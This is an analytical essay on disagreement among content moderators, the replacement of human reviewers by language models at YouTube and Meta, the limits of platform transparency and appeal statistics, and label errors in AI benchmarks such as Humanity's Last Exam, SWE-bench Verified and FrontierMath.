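Some disagreement results from the instructions reviewers are given. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own view, and prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply somebody else's rule. A researcher studying what different groups consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform training software to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones. The paper argues that many teams never choose between the two, and end up with labels that neither represent a range of opinion nor apply one standard.

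To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made almost no difference. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinion, which suggests that they filled its gaps with their own views. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. The experiment was small and offered only two answers, but random assignment makes it good evidence that unclear instructions can cause disagreement even among people who follow them.

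High agreement doesn't make the guidelines fair. Somebody has to decide whose idea of hate they contain, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can exclude minority views. They also accept that no guidelines cover every case. But following the majority of labellers' personal opinions is not automatically fairer. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which labellers who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

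In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), the computational linguist Barbara Plank argues that researchers should stop treating disagreement as a defect to remove. She separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from cases in which several answers are plausible. A majority vote gives the same label to a post that all ten labellers found toxic and one that six did. Plank wants researchers to publish every label so that others can train and test models on the spread of answers. She cites a study in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and at least a fifth of the data showed plausible variation.

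A platform can use such information too, for instance by sending a post to an expert when reviewers split six to four. It still has to keep or remove the post, so recording the disagreement only postpones that choice. The split also doesn't show whether the four reviewers in the minority were careless or had good reasons to disagree, and Plank acknowledges that telling errors from real differences of judgment is an unsolved problem.

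### How much do moderators disagree?

Few researchers have measured disagreement among working moderators. *Venire* (2024), which describes a tool for finding contested cases, identifies only two earlier studies that tried to do so directly. Both had moderators re-examine comments from large communities on Reddit, which relies mostly on volunteer moderators. The moderators disagreed with each other on 23% of comments in one study, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.46, and on 13% in the other. Their judgments differed from what had actually happened to the comments 26% to 28% of the time.

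A much larger study, *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), analysed records of 4.3 million real approvals and removals in 24 Reddit communities over the five years ending in November 2022. About one in seven of these belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators made opposite decisions.

The researchers count bots as moderators, so many of these disputes are a person undoing a bot's removal. It is unclear how many, because the researchers report that 46% of disputed actions involve a bot, but elsewhere that 87% of disputed sequences start with a bot and end with a person. If the 46% figure is right, cases disputed only among people make up about 7% of all actions. That 7% is hard to compare with the 13% and 23% above, because a dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator happens to look at the case. The communities also volunteered to publish their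 logs, and most discuss politics or other controversial subjects.

The subjects of the disputes fit the distinction between careless and more stubborn disagreement. Trolling, where the moderator has to guess what the user intended, made up almost 10% of disputed cases with a recorded reason, compared with 5% of undisputed ones. Violations of formatting rules, such as length limits, were common among undisputed cases. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, but the gap is small, and senior moderators may simply be more willing to overrule people.

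They also asked six language models to approve or remove comments, using the community's description and rules. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights approvals and removals equally. Guessing would score about 0.5 on evenly divided cases. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed and about 0.51 on disputed cases. The models were not given the surrounding conversation, so missing context probably explains some of the failures. Newer models may also do better. In disputed cases, the "correct" answer was the last moderator's decision, which another moderator might have reversed.

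Models can look better on other tasks. *SpecEval* (2025) compares human and machine judgments of whether chatbot answers comply with the developers' published rules. On a sample of 60 answers, each human rater agreed, on average, at least as well with the machine judges as with the other human raters. Raw agreement percentages for models need the same caution as those for people. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the two models closest to the human ratings matched them 79% of the time, but kappa between people and the models was only 0.34 to 0.44.

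How much reviewers agree depends on which cases they are given. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled a benchmark of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then took posts on which two language models disagreed and asked two people which model had made the better decision. Kappa was only 0.27. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second task asked a different question and allowed "both" and "neither" as answers. Still, a high average can hide a group of cases on which people agree little. One of the disputed posts was a crude insult to Christians, which one model labelled intolerant and the other merely rude. One person accepted both labels, and the other preferred "intolerant".

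### Gillespie's objection to scale as a reason to automate

Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft, disputes the argument companies often make that the number of posts justifies automated moderation. In his Logic essay, *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (2018), he argues that a platform with a billion users is a different kind of thing from a large forum. Members of a small forum know one another and can debate a hard case, but a huge platform contains many communities with incompatible values, so often no answer is right for all of them.

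Gillespie then describes how companies simplify cases to process them quickly. An outraged user has to choose a complaint from a menu, such as "hateful or abusive content". The moderator sees the image without the page it came from. The policy team turns broad principles into instructions that a contractor can apply in seconds. Each step removes information, until the work looks like a simple sorting task that software could do. But the original question was about value, meaning and offence, and in his view such decisions "should not be automated, and perhaps cannot be". The number of posts explains why a company wants software to decide, but it doesn't give the software's decisions any authority. In a later article, *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, he adds that even if automation worked, it is not clear that we should use it.

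The claim that machines perhaps can't make these decisions can be tested, and the nudity detectors he discussed in 2018 were far cruder than current language models. His claim that machines shouldn't make them doesn't depend on accuracy. It is most convincing for contested political or cultural speech and much less so for spam or formatting rules, which Reddit's moderators rarely dispute. It also doesn't provide a way to handle the queue.

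One alternative is to divide the authority. Hasinoff and Schneider (2022), in *From Scalability to Subsidiarity in Addressing Online Harm*, propose giving local groups meaningful autonomy within a large platform, so that the people who decide know the context. Reddit already works partly like this. Moderators within a community still disagree, but they share a set of local rules.

### What detailed rules gain and lose

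Discretion can also be unfair. If the outcome of a borderline case depends on which reviewer gets it, users can't predict what they may post, and two people who post the same thing can be treated differently. The Oversight Board applies a human-rights standard that requires rules to be precise and bars them from giving enforcers unlimited discretion.

Large platforms have mostly chosen detailed rules. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, describes policies for frontline reviewers as black-and-white codes that leave as little as possible to personal judgment. Expert teams can consider the purpose of a rule, but they work too slowly to handle more than a tiny fraction of decisions.

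Detailed rules also help machines. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed enforcement rules to Bluesky's short definitions, the models flagged about half as many posts, and their decisions came closer to the human labels. A given model made the same decision 95% to 96% of the time when the amount of detail changed. A company that uses one model with one set of instructions can therefore remove much of the variation between reviewers.

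Using a single model makes decisions more consistent by applying that model's reading of the policy to every case. Two models with the same Bluesky rules sometimes relied on different passages. When one called a post rude and the other called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) compares versions of the same model instructed to adopt different ideologies. On one dataset, agreement (kappa) for Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.56 between versions with the same ideology and 0.39 between versions with different ones. This consistency depends on a choice that somebody made when setting up the system, and most users will never see that choice.

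Rigid rules work worst for unusual cases. On Reddit, a bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". A language model would probably avoid that mistake, but instructions to people can be just as rigid. In the Taliban case, Meta told the Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer a user's intent, because this reduces subjectivity and bias and keeps the policy workable at scale. When the intent is unclear, reviewers remove the post by default. This makes decisions more uniform, but any news outlet that doesn't state its purpose risks having its posts removed. When reviewers vary, some of those posts stay up, and an appeal has a real chance of a different outcome.

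Platforms try to limit the damage by sending difficult cases to experts who may consider context, so the choice of cases is very important. The Pakistani outlet's case received expert review because its account was in the cross-check programme. The Urdu newspaper's appeal sat in a queue until the Oversight Board selected it.

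## What happened when platforms replaced moderators with machines?

Before March 2020, YouTube's software flagged suspicious videos and passed them to people for assessment. These reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). That March, YouTube began sending many of them home because of the Covid-19 pandemic, leaving too few to assess that many videos.

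The company let software remove many videos that no person had assessed, and accepted that some of them would be harmless. It had considered limiting removals to what its remaining staff could check, which would have kept its decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online. It tolerated the most errors in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

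To limit the damage, YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can cost a creator their channel, for videos that software had removed without human review. It assigned extra resources to appeals because it expected more of them.

The table shows what happened at YouTube. The removal figures for 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Both articles use data from YouTube's quarterly reports. The last row uses figures that Google (2022), YouTube's parent company, published two years later.

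| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | about 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% |

Appeals doubled mainly because removals nearly doubled. The share of removals that creators appealed rose only slightly, from 2.7% in the first quarter of 2020 to 2.9% in the second, but an appeal became twice as likely to succeed.

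The number of mistakes among the 11.4 million removals is much harder to determine. YouTube reinstated 161,000 of the videos, or 1.4%. If unappealed removals had been wrong as often as appealed ones, YouTube would have made about 5.6 million mistakes. Creators had less reason to appeal when a removal carried no strike, so many mistakes may have gone unchallenged.

Removals also vary widely in normal times. Neowin (2020) reports that YouTube removed almost 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, when its reviewers were at work. The increase in 2020 was only 27% compared with that quarter.

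### Why YouTube brought people back

In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human moderators. Tubefilter (2020) quotes him as saying that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". According to YouGov, he also thought the machines lacked people's understanding of cultural context and nuance.

YouTube kept using software to find videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* (2022) reports that automated systems were the first to flag 93% of the videos removed that quarter. This figure measures how the videos were found and doesn't show who decided to remove them, so a platform can report a very high rate of automated detection while people make many of the removal decisions.

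The 11% success rate in 2022 fits Mohan's explanation, but the software and policies may also have changed in the intervening two years. In 2020, YouTube also took people out of many decisions while deliberately accepting weaker evidence for removals in sensitive areas. With a stricter threshold, the same software would have made fewer wrongful removals. The episode shows what happened when a company hurriedly expanded automated removal with 2020 software, but it is much weaker evidence about the language models that platforms use now.

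### Meta's move to language models

Meta is handing review to software by choice. In March 2026, it said it would rely less on outside vendors, keep the highest-risk decisions for people, and deploy the new systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators.

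In Meta's early tests, the new systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta said the systems could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It had previously covered about 80 languages.

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over roughly half of Meta's human review requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and pointed to the quality of the decisions.

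One insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Contractors were already losing their jobs, but fewer of them will have to look at graphic material, a benefit that error rates don't measure.

Meta trained the models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A model can learn from such decisions how experienced reviewers handle exceptions, but it can also learn the reviewers' shared misunderstandings. If human reviewers make far fewer decisions in future, Meta will have fewer new examples of changing slang and new kinds of abuse to train on. YouTube said it kept human review partly because reviewers' decisions trained its software and provided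 feedback on the software's errors.

### What Meta's employees describe

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who said the change had gone badly and described "skeleton teams". Accounts of the article differ on the size of the cuts. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) says some teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size, while Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, gives half or two-thirds. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams and found Meta had disbanded them.

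The employees said the automated systems often misinterpreted context, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Because software works much faster than people, a single fault could affect more users. They also said users found it much harder to reach someone who could reverse a mistake, even if they knew somebody at the company.

In 2020, YouTube expected its software to make more mistakes and put more resources into appeals. If the employees' last complaint is right, Meta has instead made mistakes harder to correct while automating more decisions. Meta replied that users could still appeal.

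The employees spoke anonymously, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reasons to oppose the change. They are well placed to know which teams still exist and whether anyone answers internal requests, but less able to judge the system's average error rate across many languages, which requires comparing a representative sample of its decisions with correct ones.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

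Meta says it has made such a comparison. It told the Guardian that its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, when acting against violating content, and found 10% more real violations. If both figures are right, Meta reduced both kinds of error at once, so it did more than move a threshold.

The figures come from Meta's internal tests. Infobae points out that no one has independently verified them, and that Meta has not described how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Any of these details could change what the figures mean.

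Suppose that 80% of a platform's decisions concern posts in a few widely used languages, and that human reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language. A model makes 20% fewer mistakes than the reviewers in the widely used languages and 15% more in all the others. Overall, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes. Meta's average could therefore be correct even if its employees are right about errors outside English.

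The average could also hide large differences between types of content. Meta's early test on sexual solicitation found over 60% fewer mistakes. If that result and the later average are comparable, the models must have reduced mistakes by less than 13% in some other areas, and they may have made more mistakes than people in a few.

The meaning also depends on which people Meta compared the models with. A model that beats moderators who have seconds for each post may still do worse than a specialist who can read the whole conversation. Hurried moderators are a fair comparison for a manager choosing between a model and the existing workforce, but they are a low standard for judging how good moderation could be.

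Someone also had to decide which answers were correct, including when moderators disagreed. If Meta used its reviewers' past decisions as the answers, a model trained on similar decisions would have an advantage, because it would have learned the same habits.

A model with a lower error rate than people can still make more mistakes in total if it makes more decisions. For example, if it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but over 15% more decisions, the total goes up. That may still be worthwhile if the additional decisions remove enough scams or threats.

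Independent experts could settle much of this by judging random samples of human and model decisions in each language, without knowing which were which.

The claim is plausible for some kinds of content. Language models have improved a great deal since 2020, and WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reports that Meta said publicly in 2025 that the models were beginning to exceed human performance in "select policy areas". But the company that saves money from the change also designed the test and published only the averages.

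### What "less than 0.1%" leaves open

Meta also estimates the mistakes made by its whole system. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that people produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, and that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. This allows up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. The real number could be much lower, because Meta gives only an upper limit.

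Meta calculates this measure, which it calls "enforcement precision", by dividing its wrongful removals by everything that users post, including billions of items that nobody had any reason to remove. Precision usually concerns only the items that a system flags or removes.

At its high threshold, the invented platform from earlier sections removes 20,000 of the day's 10 million posts, and 5,000 of the removed posts break no rules. One removal in four is wrong, but the wrongful removals make up only 0.05% of all posts. The platform could truthfully claim that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of posts.

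Meta gives European regulators a figure that is closer to what users need. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that large platforms published about their automated systems for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and Instagram 97%. Facebook also reported taking about 172 million actions on its own initiative in the EU to enforce its terms. If 4% of these were wrong, Facebook made about 6.9 million mistakes in six months. This estimate is rough because the 96% may not apply to every kind of action.

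A company can also reduce wrongful removals by removing less. In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company has reduced its mistakes since then. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study that found Meta halved the amount of harmful content its systems removed automatically, and that hateful comments aimed at lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. These figures show why wrongful removals need to be reported alongside missed violations. They don't show that language models are inaccurate, because they concern Meta's decision to enforce less.

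Meta's own report gives reason to be cautious about such measurements. The company estimates how common violations are by labelling samples of posts. On Instagram, the estimated share of nudity and sexual activity rose in late 2025 from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. If labelling changes can raise this estimate by about half, they could also account for a small improvement in an error rate.

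Starting with its next reports, Meta will use AI to help measure how common violations are, which may make the labels more consistent. But if the models that enforce a rule and the models that check the results make the same error in interpreting a phrase, the measurements won't reveal it.

### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Platforms don't fully control the evidence from appeals. Under the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, users can challenge decisions to remove or hide their posts or suspend their accounts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

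This is a very large number of reversals, and many of those decisions would have stood without the right to appeal. But users choose which decisions to appeal, so the 30% reversal rate doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. People who know they broke the rules may not appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate. But wrongly treated users may also give up while spammers with hundreds of accounts appeal every time, which would lower the reversal rate.

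Two invented platforms can have identical appeal statistics and very different error rates, even if they decide every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 31% | 31% |

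On Platform A, one in five wrongly treated users appeals, compared with one in twenty on Platform B, perhaps because its appeal form is hard to find. Someone who sees only the 31% figure can't tell that Platform B makes four times as many mistakes.

Platforms don't decide every appeal correctly, as Meta's handling of the Al-Shifa Hospital video showed. A reversal also isn't always proof of an error, since a user may supply information that the platform didn't have.

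Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These results are better evidence about the individual cases because the people deciding them don't work for the platform. But they are an even worse estimate of the overall error rate, because the disputes are a tiny fraction of millions of decisions and come only from users who knew the body existed and cared enough to use it.

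Sometimes an outside body can't examine a case at all. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in about 65% of cases where they had removed content under their rules on restricted goods and services (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, however, the platforms could not or would not provide the content it needed for an independent review.

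Meta has said that people will keep making the final decision on appeals over the loss of an account, one of the most serious penalties a platform can impose. In June 2026, the Oversight Board recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts and more effective appeals, with human review of difficult cases, according to Infobae. Outsiders can't check the quality of those reviews without seeing the content.

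Appeal success rates are more useful for following one platform over time. When YouTube's rate rose from 25% to 50% within a quarter, the share of removals that people appealed barely changed, so a sudden rise in errors is a more likely explanation than a completely different group of people appealing. YouTube had also said beforehand that it expected more mistakes.

### What campaigners can count

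Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae. Of these, 514 occurred on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025. At that pace, Meta's total for 2026 would be almost five times that of 2025.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes the 210 incidents as account removals and severe restrictions affecting groups that work on gender, health and justice, compared with 81 the year before. The increase could reflect more errors, or more people knowing where to report them. The count would also rise if the organisation now monitors other kinds of groups or more countries, even if Meta's behaviour stayed the same. Meta denied that censorship was increasing.

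7amleh, a group that monitors restrictions on Palestinian content, suggests in its *Quarterly Report* (2026) that a fall in its numbers may reflect fewer users reporting cases rather than fewer violations of their rights.

Repro Uncensored's count doesn't show that every decision was wrong or that AI made it. Its records on appeals are also incomplete. People reported appealing in 296 cases, but the organisation documented a response in only 98 and doesn't know whether a person wrote any of them. The missing responses fit the employees' account of an appeals process that few people can reach, but some users may have received a response and not reported it.

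The cases are most useful as leads. An investigator could find that one faulty rule caused a group of similar account removals, but would need a random sample of Meta's decisions to learn how often it makes such mistakes.

### How much is automatic?

When a platform restricts a user's content or account, the DSA requires it to submit a record of the decision to a public database. Researchers can use these records to see how many decisions software makes, provided that platforms describe their decisions consistently. *Trading nuance for scale?* covers early records, most of them of automatic decisions. Platforms applied 99% of the recorded decisions throughout the EU and its neighbouring market, and manual decisions were more often limited to particular countries than automatic ones.

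TikTok reports the most complete automation. Trujillo and colleagues calculated that software both found the content and made the decision in 91% of TikTok's records in the second half of 2025. X labelled almost all of its records as manual, yet claimed to have acted on practically all of the content on the day it was created, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. But X's separate transparency report, which the DSA also requires, lists about 21 million actions that X took on its own initiative and that are missing from the database.

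Figures from platforms other than X also conflict. The table compares the database's count of actions that platforms took on their own initiative, under their own terms, with the count in their transparency reports. It also gives the precision and recall that platforms reported for their automated systems.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
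| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 98% | 94% |
| X | none | 20.9 million | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, without advertising | 0.2 million | 30.0 million | 86% | 0.15% |

Each platform's report and the database should list the same number of actions. The numbers are close for Facebook and Instagram, but TikTok's report lists about 90 million more actions than the database, and YouTube's lists roughly 175 times as many.

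The accuracy figures are just as hard to compare. X's recall of 99% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 Twitter audit, which found most hateful tweets still online after five months. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its systems miss nearly all violations, yet it reported an overall accuracy of 98.9%. The platforms probably define these measures differently. Facebook's figures are at least believable together. Its software is usually right when it acts but misses almost half of the violations.

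More data hasn't solved the problem. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the 2024 European elections. It found no meaningful change in how platforms moderated, even though several had described special measures for the elections. The team couldn't tell whether the platforms had changed very little or whether the database was too crude to show the changes. The database still had the inconsistencies that researchers had found in its first months.

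The records are least helpful on the change at Meta. The Financial Times reported that language models took over about half of the company's human review requests during 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports for the second half of that year. Trujillo and colleagues found that neither platform had classified any decision in the database as fully automated.

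## What goes wrong when human labelling is done in bulk?

Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made. AI developers train a model on one set of such labels and test it on another. The model learns any mistakes in the training labels, and mistakes in the test labels cause its correct answers to be marked wrong. Either problem can go unnoticed for a long time because few organisations check each label they buy.

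### How a labelling project works

A labelling project starts with written instructions and a few worked examples. The organisation that needs the labels then recruits workers. Researchers often use Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, online platforms where people sign up for short paid tasks. They look for specialists when the work requires a degree or a particular language.

Labellers often compare chatbot answers and choose the best one. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) mentions the use of these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to give the kind of answer people prefer.

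Suppose a company wants people to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. It asks for three opinions on each pair and pays 30 cents per opinion, so the labels cost $90,000. Nobody at the company can read all 300,000 decisions, so it compares the three opinions on each pair, mixes in test pairs with known answers, and has a supervisor relabel a small random sample.

Comparing workers' opinions exposes careless mistakes but not a misunderstanding that most of them share. Seeded test cases need answers that nobody would dispute, so they tend to be easy and measure attention better than judgment. A worker who guesses on half the pairs will get only about 75% of the seeded ones right, which the company will soon notice. But a worker who reads every answer without ever looking up whether it is true may get all the seeded pairs right. The supervisor can catch this by checking a sample, but only if they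 spend longer on each pair than the worker did.

### What pay and time limits reward

At 30 cents per comparison, a worker's hourly earnings depend entirely on speed.

| Time per comparison | Comparisons per hour | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 120 | $36.00 |
| 90 seconds | 40 | $12.00 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | $3.60 |

A worker who checks the facts in both answers earns a tenth as much as one who picks whichever answer looks more convincing. The faster worker needn't be dishonest, since the instructions may say only "choose the better answer".

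Hourly pay removes this penalty, but the company then has to control the pace another way, such as with a time limit. If the limit is two minutes, even a conscientious worker can't do a check that takes five. The labels will record which answer looks better after two minutes, and a chatbot trained on them may learn to give answers that look right on a quick check, even when they are wrong.

### Humanity's Last Exam

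Well-rewarded experts can face the same shortage of checking time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors could submit a question only if leading language models had failed it. This filter removes easy questions, but it also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts write 10,000 questions and 500 have wrong official answers. If models solve 80% of the 9,500 sound questions, the other 1,900 pass the filter, along with nearly all of the 500 bad ones. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21% before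 any human reviewer sees them.

About 13,000 questions passed the filter and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. Each received one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers and reviewers then approved the best questions. But reviewers did not have to verify the full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and after publishing the test they invited the public to report errors.

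In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used both the company's own agent and independent experts. The literature supported about half of the answers, and the verdict on about a fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

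Phan and colleagues then did their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They estimate that the disagreement rate for the whole public test is 15.4%.

Most of the gap between FutureHouse's 29% and Phan and colleagues' 18% seems to come from how the two teams counted. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let each question's author reply to objections. When they instead counted every question to which a single expert objected, their figure rose to 25%, about four points below FutureHouse's result and roughly within its margin of error. The questions also differed somewhat, since only Phan and colleagues included health.

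The two groups also applied different standards. FutureHouse asked whether published research contradicted an answer. Phan and colleagues argue that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which an outsider can't easily confirm in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. A question's author can give the reviewer a missing fact, but can also persuade the reviewer to accept a weak answer. Phan and colleagues had an interest in a low figure, so their 15.4%, which is 385 of 2,500 questions, is probably not an overestimate.

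### SWE-bench Verified

A computer can run programming tests, but a person still has to decide whether the tests are fair. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model has to change the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects to fix a problem that users reported. The change must pass tests that the model can't see, which come from the solution the project's programmers wrote.

In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove unfair problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to compare models.

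OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the test. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

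- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail.
- In 26 problems, the tests covered extra work. One description explained a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests checked the solutions to three.
- The other 7 problems had miscellaneous flaws.

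The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and models are likely to fail flawed problems. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. If they were all sound, the rate for the whole test would be 16.4%, so that is the minimum.

A problem may be unfair even if a model solves it. OpenAI found signs that every model it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned when the project had introduced it. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible without such knowledge, a perfect programmer who had never seen the solutions would score 83.6%, barely more than the best model had already scored.

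Three expert engineers screened each problem in 2024. Overly strict tests may have been hard to spot partly because they look reasonable until someone writes a correct solution that they reject. Reviewers had to imagine such solutions, which is harder than checking whether the official one works.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI has since audited that test too, using software that examined models' attempts and flagged likely flaws.

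### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. A typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer can't confirm an answer quickly.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, reports that early human reviews suggested about one FrontierMath problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, from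 an original set of 350 (*Benchmarks in Leipzig*, 2026).

If the early and final estimates count the same kind of error, the first reviews missed about seven in eight errors. Better-qualified reviewers would have been hard to find. The difference seems to be that software could now check every problem and flag the doubtful ones.

Digital Applied reports that scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed much the same. On the hardest problems, GPT-5.5's score rose from about 35% to 72.5%, though the two scores come from different reports, so the corrections may not explain the whole increase. A flawed test can still rank models correctly because every model that solves a problem loses the mark when the official answer is wrong. But the test is much less useful for measuring how much mathematics a model can do.

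### Comparing the error rates

An error rate from one of these audits applies to the rest of a test only if the auditors chose their questions fairly. *SALUS* (2026) took a random sample of 200 tasks from BIRD, a test in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 (34%). This suggests that roughly 520 of the test's 1,534 tasks are faulty, give or take about 100. BIRD's own team had meanwhile reviewed and updated the test but left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

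| Test | Auditor | Questions examined | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Phan and colleagues | A sample of 300 | 15.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | 29% |
| BIRD | *SALUS* | 200 at random | 34% |
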